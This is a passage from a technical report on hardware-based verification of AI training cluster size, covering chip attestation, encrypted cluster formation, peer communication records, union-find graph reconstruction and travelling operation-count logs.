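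Petrie and Aarne consider the NIC a strong candidate location for their monitoring logic because it sits on the main data path between servers. They warn that readings from a component off that path, such as a server's management module, may be easier to falsify. A company other than the accelerator's maker can supply the NIC, as Amazon does for its NVL72 systems. Amazon's Nitro system already uses NICs as a security boundary between customers' virtual machines. Records from such a NIC would be better evidence about Amazon's customers than about Amazon, because Amazon controls the device.

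A NIC record would miss all NVLink traffic, but this is less of a problem for large runs, because a group too large for one NVLink domain has to exchange data some other way, normally through NICs. Counting the chips behind those NICs is harder. If one tray handled all of a rack's outside traffic, the NICs in the other 17 trays would have nothing to record, and an auditor would need data from the GPUs or NVLink switches to find the remaining 68 chips.

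| Recording point | What it sees | What it misses | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | Bytes on each NVLink and over PCIe; the peer's address during an NVLink transfer, though current counters don't use it | Where data goes after it reaches the NIC or host | The manufacturer supplies the firmware; the operator runs the driver |
| NIC | The far NIC's address for each connection, and the bytes it sends and receives | NVLink traffic; which GPU produced the data; the other servers in a SHARP reduction | The manufacturer or cloud provider supplies the firmware; the operator sets most addresses |
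| Switch | Source and destination addresses, and bytes on each port; no packets at all in an optical circuit switch | GPUs behind a NIC; the contributors to a sum from another switch | The operator, using the manufacturer's software |
| Management software | Devices, connections and job assignments across the cluster | Equipment outside its network; bytes per peer, unless the devices supply them | The operator; for NCCL, whoever runs the job |

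## How can a chip prove which chip it is connected to?

In practice, a chip needs a secret key to prove its identity, because the proof must rely on something the chip can use but nobody can copy. A network address or serial number isn't enough, because anyone who has seen it can repeat it.

### Device keys, challenges and attestation

Each chip would hold two linked keys. The private key stays inside the chip and produces digital signatures, which anyone can check with the public key. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a dedicated security module in the device should generate the pair. NVIDIA already puts a signing key in its GPUs. According to its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, NVIDIA fuses this key into the chip at manufacture, and no software, firmware or host system can read it. The manufacturer also uses its own key to sign a certificate stating that a particular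 public key belongs to one of its devices.

Suppose chip A is about to exchange data with chip B. A typical exchange of proofs would run as follows:

1. A generates a random number and sends it to B as a challenge, along with a temporary public value for setting up a session key.
2. B generates its own temporary value. It signs both values and A's number with its private key, and returns the signature with its certificate.
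3. A checks the certificate against the manufacturer's public key, and the signature against the public key in the certificate.
4. B challenges A in the same way.
5. From the two temporary values, both chips compute the same session key, which protects the data that follows.

The random number prevents anyone from reusing a recorded answer. The signed temporary values matter more for a peer record because they prevent a device between the two chips from reading the data or changing it unnoticed. Such a device could pass A's challenge to the real B and return the answer, but it couldn't compute the session key. A's record of B would therefore identify the chip that can decrypt the data. It would not show whether B is in the next rack or another building, or what B does with the data afterwards.

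B's identity is of little use if B runs altered firmware that keeps false records. Attestation provides evidence of which firmware B is running. B's security hardware hashes the firmware and signs the hash, and a verifier compares the hash with those of approved versions. Many devices do this through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for exchanging certificates, challenges and signed measurements such as firmware hashes. NVIDIA's *SPDM over MCTP DSP0275 1.0* (2025) lists two NVIDIA network devices, ConnectX-7 and BlueField-3, as supporting SPDM.

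NVIDIA uses SPDM in its confidential computing mode, which protects a customer's data from whoever runs the server. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the driver on the server's main processor opens an SPDM session with the GPU and agrees on a key with it. No program can run on the GPU until attestation succeeds. This attestation proves the GPU's identity to the software that will use it, but a peer record would need the same proof between accelerators.

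NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup. For peer records, two chips would have to repeat it whenever they set up a new connection; otherwise, an operator could replace one of them during a run. This shouldn't be much of a burden, because large runs already restart often. Petrie and Aarne mention that Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or more than eight times a day.

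An attacker who extracted a chip's private key could impersonate that chip from any other machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur treat sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope for NVIDIA's design.

### A register of real chips

A certificate shows that the manufacturer vouched for a key, but an auditor counting chips also needs to know that keys and chips match one to one. If a chip had two certified keys, it could use one to work with a group of 7,500 chips and the other with a second group. The records would then show two groups with no chip in common. Certified keys that belonged to no chip would let an operator invent chips. An auditor needs a register that links every key to a manufactured chip.

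The closest existing thing is NVIDIA Device Identity Services, a public web endpoint through which the manufacturer supplies the certificates needed for attestation. Petrie and Aarne note that a lookup table of device keys would also typically come from the manufacturer. For agreements between countries that don't trust the same manufacturer, they suggest that each party monitoring production should publish its own table, so that others can check the tables for consistency.

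The chip's fabricator could supply an independent count. nacicankaya's Substack post *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* proposes using the Electronic Chip ID (ECID), a number that factories burn into one-time fuses while a chip is still part of a silicon wafer. The ECID typically encodes the production lot, the wafer and the chip's position on the wafer. TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, would arrange its list of IDs in a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes that reduces a dataset to one fingerprint. It would publish only the fingerprint and keep the list secret, but nobody could later remove a chip from the list without changing the fingerprint.

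The existence of TSMC's list is inferred, though reasonably, since the standard for such IDs dates from 2013. The proposal solves only part of the problem. An ECID is a serial number, not a secret, so a chip can't use it to answer a challenge. The register would have to store the chip's public key beside the ECID. A Blackwell GPU contains two large pieces of silicon in one package, so the register would also need to record which pieces went into which GPU. An inspector reads the ECID through the chip's test pins, an interface that Nertney and Mandakolathur say NVIDIA disables in confidential mode. Checking the silicon against the register would probably require taking the chip out of service.

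### Encrypted cluster formation

Proving identity for each connection is enough for two chips, but a large cluster needs a way to set up thousands of connections before a job starts. Petrie and Aarne's register of approved connections is part of a procedure for this, called encrypted cluster formation. The procedure relies on the secure processor beside each accelerator in the flexHEG design, which they call a guarantee processor. If A has to send data to B and C, the steps are:

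1. The operator declares a directed graph of the possible connections, with a unique ID for each device. Here it contains an arrow from A to B and another from A to C.
2. A's guarantee processor reads the graph and lists the devices to which A will send data, B and C.
3. It looks up the public keys of B and C.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the encryption engine on A's output path.
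5. It encrypts the session key once with B's public key and once with C's, and sends each device its copy.
6. B and C decrypt their copies with their private keys. They can also check that A has approval to communicate with them.
7. They load A's session key into the engines on their input paths, and can now decrypt what A sends.

A chip D that isn't in the graph might still receive A's packets, for example because someone changed a switch's forwarding table, but it couldn't read them. If B has to send data back to A, the graph also needs an arrow from B to A, and B distributes its own session key.

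Before the procedure could support a peer record, A would also have to sign the message in step 5 with its device key, so that B could be sure whose session key it was loading. Encrypting a message with B's public key ensures that only B can read it, but doesn't prove who sent it, because B's public key isn't secret. The seven steps include only an optional approval check at the receiving end.

### Who receives the configuration

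A's guarantee processor can get the public keys in step 3 either from an outside governance system that approves the connections or from a local table. Only the first option reports the cluster's configuration to an outside body. With a local table, each guarantee processor can identify its own connections, but nobody outside learns about them unless someone later collects the records.

In the approval version, the certificate can also include limits on bandwidth or time. Petrie and Aarne point out that a central service would reduce the amount of public-key cryptography, which could matter in very large clusters. If 100,000 devices all had to send data directly to one another, step 5 would require about ten billion separate encryptions. The 1,024-chip run in the earlier example needs far fewer, because a chip in a middle stage has only 11 peers. However, no job could start while the service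 was unreachable, and developers would have to tell an outside body about each job in advance.

In either version, an auditor still needs byte counts to learn which of the permitted links a job used. The encryption engines would be a good place to count bytes, because an engine on the input path has to select the right sender's key for each packet. It could keep a total for each sender by adding up the bytes it successfully decrypts under each key. These totals would be more useful than the output engine's, which uses one key for all destinations and so could not separate the data sent to B from the data sent to C.

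### One session key per sender

The procedure could instead give each pair of devices its own key. Petrie and Aarne chose one key per sender because AI workloads often send the same data to many devices. If a GPU has to send a block to seven others, it encrypts the block once, and a switch that supports copying can send the encrypted block to all seven. With pairwise keys, the GPU would have to encrypt the block seven times and send each version separately.

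The weakness is that every receiver holds its senders' keys. Petrie and Aarne's design uses AES-GCM, a symmetric encryption method, so the same key encrypts and decrypts. An attacker who took control of C could therefore use A's session key to read anything A sent to B, or to send B data that appeared to come from A. In the second case, B would record A as the sender instead of C. With pairwise keys (a separate key for each pair of chips), C would not have the key for the connection between A and B.

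To reduce the risk, Petrie and Aarne suggest that A occasionally use its private key, which C doesn't have, to sign a hash that covers the hashes of its earlier transmissions. B could compare the signed value with what it had received, and a forged block would cause a mismatch. Signing every packet would be far too slow, but one signature a second on a 400 Gbit/s connection would cover up to 50 gigabytes. B would detect a forgery only after receiving it, and Petrie and Aarne warn that the check has to account for dropped packets, because otherwise an ordinary network fault would look like a forgery.

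### Switches that process data

An ordinary switch can forward an encrypted packet without a key because it reads only the address. A switch that adds up gradients, as in NVIDIA's SHARP, needs a key, because if A and B encrypt their gradients under different keys, the sum of the encrypted numbers is meaningless.

Such a switch would have to join the cluster as a device with its own ID in the declared graph. It would receive the session keys of the servers below it, decrypt their data, add it up, encrypt the sum under its own key and send it on. The switch would need a key from each server that contributed to the sum, so an auditor could use the list of those keys to identify the contributors. But anyone who took control of the switch would have the session keys and unencrypted gradients of every server below it, so its firmware would need at least as much scrutiny as a GPU's.

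NVIDIA's switches already have part of what they would need to prove which GPUs they are connected to. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* describes a switch tray for GB200 systems in which separate security chips sign hashes of the firmware, including the NVLink switches' firmware. Each signing key has a certificate chain that leads back to NVIDIA, and an outside verifier can retrieve the signed hashes through the tray's management controller. The signed hashes are evidence of what software the switch runs, but they don't include a list of the GPUs connected to it.

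Encryption may also conflict with the switch's ability to copy data. gentic.news, citing a GitHub ticket, reports that this feature, called NVLink multicast, doesn't work in Blackwell's confidential mode, and that one large model ran 61% slower as a result. This is weak evidence, but a slowdown like that would lead operators to turn encryption off.

### The cost of encrypting everything

Petrie and Aarne estimate the amount of computation needed to encrypt a chip's traffic with AES-GCM. The 256-bit version applies 14 rounds of about four operations to each byte, which they round to 50 operations. Checking that nobody has altered the data adds about half as much again, for a total of 75. An H100 can send and receive 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink, counting both directions, and can perform 1.98 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second. The share of its capacity needed is therefore:

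(900 × 10^9 × 75) / (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 0.034, or about 3%

The same formula gives the cost for other connections:

| Data encrypted | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Share of an H100's operations |
|---|---|---|
| All NVLink traffic | 900 | 3.4% |
| All PCIe traffic | 128 | 0.5% |
| All traffic to and from the chip's memory | 3,000 | 11% |

The PCIe formula in Petrie and Aarne's report repeats the memory bandwidth of 3,000 GB/s, which would give 11%. Their stated answer of about 0.5% is correct for 128 GB/s, the PCIe bandwidth they use elsewhere.

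These percentages are rough estimates of how much extra circuitry or energy encryption would need, not of how much a current H100 would slow down if it encrypted NVLink traffic in software. The H100 reaches 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second only in matrix multiplication. AES uses different operations, which would have to run on much slower parts of the chip. Dedicated circuits avoid this problem, and Petrie and Aarne note that NICs commonly have them, running at up to 800 Gbit/s.

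Dedicated circuits also add little delay. AES-GCM produces a stream of random-looking bits from the key and a counter, then combines the stream with the data in one simple step. The hardware can prepare the stream before the data arrives and send the authentication tag (the value that reveals alterations) slightly after the data. The counter must never repeat under the same key, because an attacker could use the repetition to forge messages. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, NVIDIA's software replaces the key before the counter runs out. The receiver keeps its own count, so a recorded message fails the check if someone sends it again.

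### Checking only a random sample

A chip without enough encryption hardware to authenticate all its traffic could authenticate only some of it. Petrie and Aarne describe a scheme in which chip A privately gives chip B a secret key and a random seed. The seed determines which blocks of data get a genuine authentication tag, on average one in every *N*. The other blocks get a fake tag that looks the same. B then checks a random subset of the genuine tags, so even an attacker who controlled another device with the seed couldn't be sure which blocks B would check.

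This takes much less computation, and it works well against large-scale forgery. If *N* is 1,000 and B checks half of the genuine tags, B has a 1 in 2,000 chance of detecting each altered block. An attacker who altered 1,000 blocks would have a 39% chance of being caught, and one who altered 10,000 would have a 99% chance. A single exchange of gradients for a 70-billion-weight model contains well over 100,000 one-megabyte blocks, so an attacker who forged even one such exchange would almost certainly be caught. Forged short messages could go undetected, so Petrie and Aarne suggest always authenticating the most important ones, such as those about operation counts.

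Hardware details could still reveal which blocks are in the sample. If the encryption circuits switched on only for the genuine tags, an attacker could identify those blocks from the chip's power use, so the circuits would have to run all the time. If B stopped immediately after a failed check, an attacker could test which alterations went unnoticed, so Petrie and Aarne would make B's response partly random.

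The scheme leaves the data unencrypted, which can make peer records incomplete even if secrecy isn't the goal. A hidden chip could copy the gradients from a cable, and neither A nor B would have an entry for it. With full encryption, the hidden chip couldn't read the gradients because it would have no key. O'Gara and colleagues suggest occasional random challenges as another fallback for chips without encryption hardware, and likewise expect them to be less secure.

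### What NVIDIA ships

NVIDIA has added much of the necessary hardware to the last three generations of its data-centre GPUs because its customers want to run confidential models on other companies' servers.

Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, can encrypt traffic over PCIe but not over NVLink. Its multi-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, covers eight GPUs and four NVLink switches in one server but leaves the data between the GPUs unencrypted. NVIDIA says that attestation measures both the GPUs and the switches.

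Blackwell also encrypts NVLink, for up to eight GPUs assigned to one virtual machine. A reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, says that Blackwell has dedicated circuits that encrypt at close to the link's full speed. The feature became available after the chips did. One user in the thread couldn't get NVLink to work in confidential mode on an eight-GPU system, but later confirmed that it worked with a newer driver.

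The Rubin generation extends this from one server to a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 main processors, including NVLink, and calls it the first rack-scale platform of its kind. NVIDIA says the system is in full production. For traffic between racks, Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that NVIDIA's DOCA networking software can encrypt data at up to 800 Gbit/s.

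A rack contains dozens of devices, each with its own keys and firmware, and a verifier has to confirm that they all belong to one system. The programme of the CC Summit (2026), a confidential computing conference, lists a talk on how NVIDIA attests GPUs, processors and switches together, and on its approach to confidential computing across several nodes.

### Encryption in open standards

Several industry standards also protect traffic between devices, but encrypting a link doesn't necessarily identify the accelerator at the far end.

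MACsec, an Ethernet standard, encrypts data on one link at a time. If two servers communicate through a switch, each shares a key with the switch rather than with the other server. A MACsec session is therefore evidence of which device is next on the path. If the operator configured the key by hand, the session shows only that both devices have that key.

The Ultra Ethernet Consortium, a group of companies adapting Ethernet to AI and scientific computing, published its first full specification in 2025. The specification includes optional encryption between network endpoints, through any switches in between, so it comes closer to identifying a distant peer. But the endpoints in a job can share key material, so they don't have to store a separate key for each of tens of thousands of peers. When they do share it, a valid packet shows only that the sender belongs to the job, and an auditor would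 need a device key to establish which member sent it.

UALink is an open alternative to NVLink that connects up to 1,024 accelerators. Its specification, published in 2025, also includes optional encryption and authentication. Like Ultra Ethernet's, these features are designed to protect the cluster operator's traffic, not to produce evidence for an auditor.

| Technology | Where encryption begins and ends | What a valid packet shows about the sender |
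|---|---|---|
| MACsec | At the two ends of one Ethernet link | It is the next device on the path, often a switch |
| Ultra Ethernet | At the network endpoints, such as NICs | It belongs to the same job, if members share key material |
| UALink | At accelerators in one scale-up network | It has a key for that traffic |
| Encrypted NVLink | At GPUs in one server (Blackwell) or rack (Rubin) | It belongs to the same protected system |

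### What an outside auditor could learn

None of these products or standards appears to give an outside auditor a signed list of a chip's peers. The nearest equivalent is the attestation of a Rubin rack, which could provide credible evidence that 72 particular GPUs form one protected system. This attestation describes the authorised cluster within the rack, but it doesn't include byte counts or identify which other racks took part in the run.

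Confidential computing also trusts the wrong party for this use. NVIDIA's documentation describes a type of deployment for AI labs that rent dedicated machines, in which the lab's software and administrators are trusted but the owner of the machines is not. NVIDIA launched a service for such customers, Confidential Bare Metal, on 21 October 2026, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). An auditor, however, can't rely on the lab, which might hide something. The lab could prove the identity of each device it declared, but its administrators would choose which devices to declare.

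Some of the privacy features would also hinder an auditor. In full confidential mode, NVIDIA's GPUs turn off their performance counters, because an outsider could use them to infer what the chip is doing. They also limit the server's management controller to anonymous information about the card's health. A peer record would need an exception to these rules, such as byte counts that only the chip's signed firmware could read and release. Adding this exception seems like less work than designing encrypted links, which NVIDIA has already done, but NVIDIA would have to add it because its GPUs run only firmware it has signed.

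## How would an auditor rebuild a cluster from the records?

Once chips can prove their identities, an auditor could rebuild a cluster in two ways. Each chip could keep peer records, which the auditor later collects and joins. Or each chip could attach a log to the data it sends, so that the list of contributors grows as the data moves from chip to chip. Peer records are simpler and identify the communicating group. The travelling log identifies the contributing set but requires secure hardware on every path into a chip.

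### The fields of a peer record

There is no standard format for a peer record. A record of 64 bytes would have room for everything an auditor needs to rebuild the groups:

| Field | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Identity of the chip that keeps the record | 16 |
| Identity of its peer | 16 |
| Bytes sent to the peer | 8 |
| Bytes received from the peer | 8 |
| Start of the period | 8 |
| Length of the period | 4 |
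| Type of link and serial number of the record | 4 |

Each identity could be a hash of the device's public key. The chip would take its peer's identity from the authenticated connection. A typical digital signature adds 64 bytes, so signing each record separately would double its size. A chip could instead use one signature for all its records from a given period.

Both chips record the same exchange, so an auditor can compare the two records. If A's record lists 140 gigabytes sent to B, B's should list 140 gigabytes received from A. Small differences would be normal, because the chips' clocks don't agree exactly and networks resend lost packets.

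*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more detailed log of what information each flexHEG device sent to which other devices. A developer could use it to prove, for example, that a model's weights had never left a particular set of chips. Baker and colleagues suggest a simpler method, in which the main processor in charge of a job would list the identities of the job's chips in a certificate, so that an added or missing chip could stand out. The certificate would identify the cluster's members but include no byte counts, and an auditor would have to trust that one processor.

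Cloud companies already collect rougher versions of these records. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Huawei Cloud researchers and academics built to diagnose slow training jobs on a platform whose customers don't disclose how they set up their jobs. The platform's network switches record when each flow of data started, how long it lasted, its size, its source and destination addresses, and the switches it crossed, but the records carry no device signatures.

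### Joining records into groups

The auditor builds a communication graph by drawing each chip as a point and joining two points with a line if the chips exchanged enough data. A connected component is a set of points that can all reach one another along the lines and can reach no others. Executive Order 14110 used a similar idea in "transitively connected", but its lines were cables rather than exchanges that took place.

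A standard algorithm called union-find finds the components:

1. Put every chip in a set of its own, with itself as the set's representative.
2. Take a record and look up the representatives of the two chips it names.
3. If they differ, merge the two sets and keep the representative of the larger one. If they are the same, do nothing.
4. Repeat until no records remain. Each remaining set is one group, and its size is the number of chips in it.

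The algorithm finds a set's representative by following a chain of pointers from chip to chip. It shortens each chain as it goes, so lookups stay fast even in very large sets. A cluster of 30,000 chips with 100 peers each would produce three million records per period, which an ordinary laptop could process in seconds.

### An example with six servers

Suppose the hall with servers A to F, each with eight chips, has a different workload from before. A exchanges data with B, B with C, and D with E. F works alone. The groups grow as the auditor adds the records:

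| Records added | Groups |
|---|---|
| None | 48 groups of one chip |
| NVLink records inside each server | Six groups of 8 |
| A–B | 16 (A and B); C, D, E and F have 8 each |
| B–C | 24 (A, B and C); D, E and F have 8 each |
| D–E | 24 (A, B and C), 16 (D and E), 8 (F) |

A and C are in the same group although they never exchanged data directly. A record of a direct exchange would not have changed the result, because both chips would already have had the same representative.

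Without the NVLink records, the largest cluster in the hall would appear to have three chips instead of 24. With eight-way tensor parallelism, the first chip in each server holds the same slice of the model, so it averages gradients only with the first chips of other servers. The second chips average with one another, and so on. Using only records from the scale-out network, the auditor would find eight groups of three chips in A, B and C, eight pairs in D and E, and no records for F's chips.

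NVLink records from server A alone would be enough to reconstruct the 24-chip group, because each group of three has one member in A. Switches on the scale-out network can't record NVLink traffic, so Jiang and colleagues use the platform's wiring plan and merge any groups that cover exactly the same servers. All eight groups of three cover A, B and C, so this rule would merge them correctly. On an internal cluster of 2,880 GPUs, their method identified 19 jobs from one minute of traffic, and the customers confirmed the result.

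The rule can mistake two jobs on the same servers for one. If two jobs each used four chips in server A and four in server B, the rule would merge them into one job of 16 chips. NVLink records would show that the two sets of four chips in each server never exchanged data.

### One missing line and one false line

If the line between B and C is missing, the group of 24 splits into 16 and 8. Eight pairs of chips connect B to C, and each exchange appears in two records, one from each end. If the auditor accepts a record from either end, the line disappears only when all 16 records are missing. If A and C also exchanged data, as in a ring, even that loss would not split the group.

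A false line is more damaging. If a single record wrongly links a chip in C to one in D, the groups of 24 and 16 become one group of 40. Correct records can't undo the merge, because the algorithm only joins sets. In a large data centre, one such error could make two permitted runs of 15,000 chips look like one run of 30,000.

An auditor could require matching records from both chips before drawing a line between them. This would remove false lines that only one chip reported, but it would also miss more real ones. If each record had an independent 1% chance of being lost, requiring both records would miss about 2% of the real lines, while accepting either would miss 0.01%.

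Shared equipment can also create misleading lines. If all six servers read their training data from one storage server, including it as a point in the graph would join all 48 chips. Leaving it out avoids this, but then the graph misses any gradients that chips exchanged through storage. A switch that adds up gradients for several jobs would also join those jobs' chips if it were a single point, so the auditor should give each job's reduction its own point.

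### Choosing the period

The period each graph covers has to be long enough to include every kind of exchange that connects a job's chips. If a run averages its gradients every ten seconds, a graph of one second of traffic will often show the copies of the model as separate clusters, while a graph of one minute will include about six rounds of averaging.

A graph built from a long period of records can join unrelated jobs. Suppose eight-chip servers A and B work together on Monday, and B works with a third, C, on Tuesday for a different customer. A graph covering both days contains a group of 24 chips, although no more than 16 ever worked together. Over a year, ordinary reassignment of servers could join nearly every chip in a data centre into one group.

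Chips should therefore record short periods, because an auditor can combine 60 one-minute records into an hourly one but can't divide an hourly record into minutes. The auditor could then build a separate graph for each hour and follow groups from one hour to the next by their shared members. A group of 30,000 chips that replaces four failed ones a day would be easy to follow. Union-find can't efficiently undo a merge, so instead of deleting old records, the auditor would start from scratch for each graph, which takes only seconds.

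### Choosing the byte threshold

If the auditor set no minimum number of bytes for a connection, a single network test between C and D would join their groups, but too high a minimum would exclude real connections.

In ordinary training, gradient traffic is usually far larger than monitoring and control traffic, so the auditor can choose from a wide range of thresholds to separate them. In the earlier run of 1,024 chips, each chip sends about 8.5 gigabytes of gradients to the next copy in every step, or about 51 gigabytes a minute with ten-second steps. A threshold of one gigabyte a minute would keep that traffic and remove the monitoring and control messages.

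Low-communication training could fall below the per-minute threshold. In the earlier 128-chip pods with a 1 Gbit/s limit, each chip's equal share is at most 59 megabytes a minute. But with a synchronisation every 500 steps, each chip would send about 38 gigabytes a day. An auditor could add a second threshold of, for example, ten gigabytes a day, which would catch these exchanges and still exclude light monitoring traffic.

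A threshold for each pair of chips also misses traffic that is spread thinly. If each of 1,000 chips in one group sends 0.5 gigabytes a minute to a different chip in another group, no pair reaches a threshold of one gigabyte a minute, but the first group sends the second 500 gigabytes a minute in total. To catch this, the auditor could first use a high threshold to find groups and then add up all the traffic between them. Repeating the calculation at several thresholds would also help. An auditor could be more confident in a group of 24 chips that stayed the same at thresholds from one megabyte to ten gigabytes a minute than in one that changed at every threshold.

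### How much data the records would take up

If a chip has 100 peers and writes one 64-byte record for each of them every minute, it produces:

100 × 64 × 1,440 = 9.2 million bytes, or about 9 megabytes per day

One signature per minute adds about 0.1 megabytes. The total for 30,000 chips would be about 280 gigabytes a day, or 27 terabytes over a 98-day run, which would fit on a few hard disks.

Many chips would produce less log data. A chip with 11 peers, as in the 1,024-chip run, would produce about one megabyte a day. A chip that exchanged data with each of 30,000 others every minute would produce about 2.8 gigabytes a day. That could strain the memory of a small security processor, but it is a tiny fraction of the 4,300 terabytes that a 400 Gbit/s NIC can send in a day.

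### Giving the auditor only group sizes

Besides the size of a run, the full graph would reveal how the developer divided the work among chips, which the developer may regard as a trade secret. Jiang and colleagues use flow records to work out which pairs of chips average gradients and which pass results along a pipeline. Replacing the chips' identities with random labels wouldn't hide this arrangement, because the pattern of connections would remain.

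To check a rule about cluster size, the auditor may need only the cluster sizes, 24, 16 and 8. The simplest way to provide them is to run union-find in a program that both sides have inspected, on a processor that can attest to its software. The chips would encrypt their records for that program, which would release only the sizes. The auditor could then check that they add up to 48, the number of chips in the register. The program should also report how many records name a device that isn't in the register.

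If the two sides can't agree on a processor to trust, they could use secure multiparty computation, in which several parties jointly calculate a result without showing one another their data. Cryptographers have been working on versions for graphs for at least a decade. *Trinqet* (2026), which describes how to privately count triangles and quadrangles in distributed graphs, cites related systems from 2015 to 2025. No version for peer records appears to have been published.

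Multiparty computation protects the inputs, but its output can still reveal too much. In *GRAND* (Azogagh, Birba and colleagues, 2024), an adversary who sees only how many neighbours each pair of nodes has in common can reconstruct the graph, except where different graphs would give the same counts.

Group sizes reveal much less. Even if an auditor knows that each server works on only one job, there are 60 ways to assign six servers to groups of 24, 16 and 8 chips. The auditor could narrow this down by asking for the sizes more than once. For example, if it could request them again without C's records, the group of 24 would shrink to 16, which would show that C belonged to it. The two sides would so need to agree in advance on which questions are allowed. Hourly sizes would also reveal when each run started, grew and stopped, so a developer might prefer to release only the largest size each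 month.

### A log that travels with the data

Peer records show that chips exchanged data but not what their work contributed to. Petrie and Aarne outline a method for counting all the operations that could have contributed to a result, even if many chips performed them. It relies on an interlock, a secure component that all data must pass through when entering or leaving an accelerator. They assume that the interlock can count the accelerator's operations, for example from performance counters, program code or power use.

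The method has four steps:

1. The operator turns each accelerator off for long enough to erase its memory, then turns it on again.
2. The interlock creates a new session ID and sets that session's operation count to zero.
3. Whenever the accelerator sends data, the interlock adds a prefix containing its whole log, which lists every source it has learned of and the highest count it has for each.
4. The receiving interlock adds any new sources to its own log. For a source it already has, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

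Keeping a separate count for each source prevents double counting. Suppose chip X performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to Y, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a single total, Y would report 3,000, and X would add this to its own 2,000 to get 5,000. With separate counts, the logs develop as follows:

| Event | X's log | Y's log |
|---|---|---|
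| X performs 2,000 operations | X: 2,000 | Y: 0 |
| X sends data to Y | X: 2,000 | X: 2,000; Y: 0 |
| Y performs 1,000 operations | X: 2,000 | X: 2,000; Y: 1,000 |
| Y sends data to X | X: 2,000; Y: 1,000 | X: 2,000; Y: 1,000 |

The total is 3,000, which is correct. If X then performs 500 more operations and sends data to Y again, its new count of 2,500 replaces the old 2,000. Adding the two would count the first 2,000 operations twice. A session's count never falls, so the higher count is always the newer one, even if messages arrive out of order.

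The log also reflects the direction and order of exchanges. If B sends data to C at noon and A sends data to B an hour later, A's work can't have reached C. C's log would contain B but not A, whereas a graph of the day's peer records would put all three in one group. Distributed databases use a similar technique, called a vector clock, to work out which events could have influenced others.

The total covers all work that could have influenced the result, whether or not it did. A chip that had served users for a month before joining a training run would add a month of unrelated operations to the total, unless the operator restarted it first. Petrie and Aarne also mention that the log could miss some work, such as failed attempts to generate synthetic training examples, because the chip never sends them on.

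### Would the prefix fit on small messages?

Petrie and Aarne estimate that a log of one million sources would take about 30 megabytes. Each accelerator needs 16 bytes for its session ID, 12 bytes for its count and one bit to distinguish it from outside data. The total is just over 28 megabytes, close to their estimate. An eight-byte count would be too small, because an H100 working at 40% of its peak rate would overflow it in about 13 hours.

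They argue that another 30 megabytes is insignificant beside the gigabytes that accelerators typically send one another. This is true of a whole round of gradient averaging, but the software divides a round into many smaller transfers. In the earlier example with 32 copies of a 70-billion-weight model, a ring moves the gradients in pieces of about 137 megabytes. In tensor parallelism, a 134-megabyte exchange among eight chips is split into transfers of about 17 megabytes. Messages to experts can be smaller still, because one token takes only 16 kilobytes at a width of 8,192.

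If every transfer carried a full prefix, the additional data would be:

| Transfer | Size | 1,024 sources | 30,000 sources | 1 million sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piece of the gradients | 137 MB | 0.02% | 0.6% | 20% |
| Tensor-parallel transfer | 17 MB | 0.2% | 5% | 167% |
| 64 tokens for one expert | 1 MB | 3% | 80% | 27 times the data |
| One token for one expert | 16 kB | 175% | 51 times the data | 1,700 times the data |

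The prefix therefore suits gradient averaging at any likely cluster size, but it would make expert parallelism impractical in a large cluster. The interlock would also have to compare two long logs whenever a message arrived, which could be harder than sending the extra bytes.

Sending only the entries that had changed since the last message to the same peer would save most of this. During tensor parallelism, the eight chips in a server exchange data thousands of times before they receive anything from another server. Only their own eight counts change in that time, so an update would take about 224 bytes. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that intermediate devices could summarise the counts of whole groups.

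The chips in a rack could also share a log. If all 72 used one session ID and one total, a run on 30,000 chips would need only 417 entries, or about 12 kilobytes. This would suit an interlock in the NIC, which couldn't monitor NVLink traffic and so would have to treat anything the rack sent as possibly influenced by any of its chips. The log would show only how many racks took part, so the auditor would need another record to establish how many chips in each rack did.

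The end of a long message could also contain work that its prefix doesn't count, if the chip sends the prefix first and keeps calculating while it sends the data. Petrie and Aarne would include an allowance for these operations, and the interlock would stop the message if the chip exceeded it. The error would not grow as data passed from chip to chip, because each receiver keeps the highest count instead of adding counts together. Even an allowance of one second at full speed for each of 30,000 H100s would add about 3 × 10^19 operations, which is negligible compared with 10^26.

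The interlock would also have to hold back incoming data until the message ended, so that the data couldn't affect the part still to be sent. At full NVLink speed, a one-second message would require a buffer of about 450 gigabytes. Messages would have to be much shorter than a second, which would again add the overhead of frequent prefixes.

### Runs split into successive stages

A developer could divide a large run into stages and describe them as unrelated jobs. Suppose 30,000 H100s train a model in four 24.5-day stages, with each later stage starting from the weights saved at the end of the previous one. Each stage uses about 2.5 × 10^25 operations, and the whole run just exceeds 10^26. An auditor could tell from peer records that the same 30,000 chips worked together four times, but not whether each later job began with the previous job's weights.

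Petrie and Aarne note that connection records would not expose a developer who described successive parts of one training run as separate jobs. The records could, however, expose a developer who claimed to use 80% of a data centre for serving users when the whole site was training one model.

The travelling log keeps the stages linked. Unless the operator restarts the chips, their session IDs stay the same and their counts keep rising. Restarted chips lose the weights and have to load them from storage. Data that leaves a workload can carry a signed certificate containing the workload's log, so the saved weights would arrive with the counts from the previous stage. By the end of the fourth stage, the log's counts would cover all 10^26 operations, including any by chips that had since been moved or scrapped.

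Detailed logs also help when a developer combines several results. If two models started from the same saved weights, their logs contain the same early session IDs, so an auditor could count that shared work once. With only a total for each model, the auditor couldn't separate the shared part.

However, one chip can have several session IDs. If the operator restarted all 30,000 chips between stages, the four-stage run would have 120,000 session IDs. To count chips, the auditor would need a signed link from each session ID to a device key.

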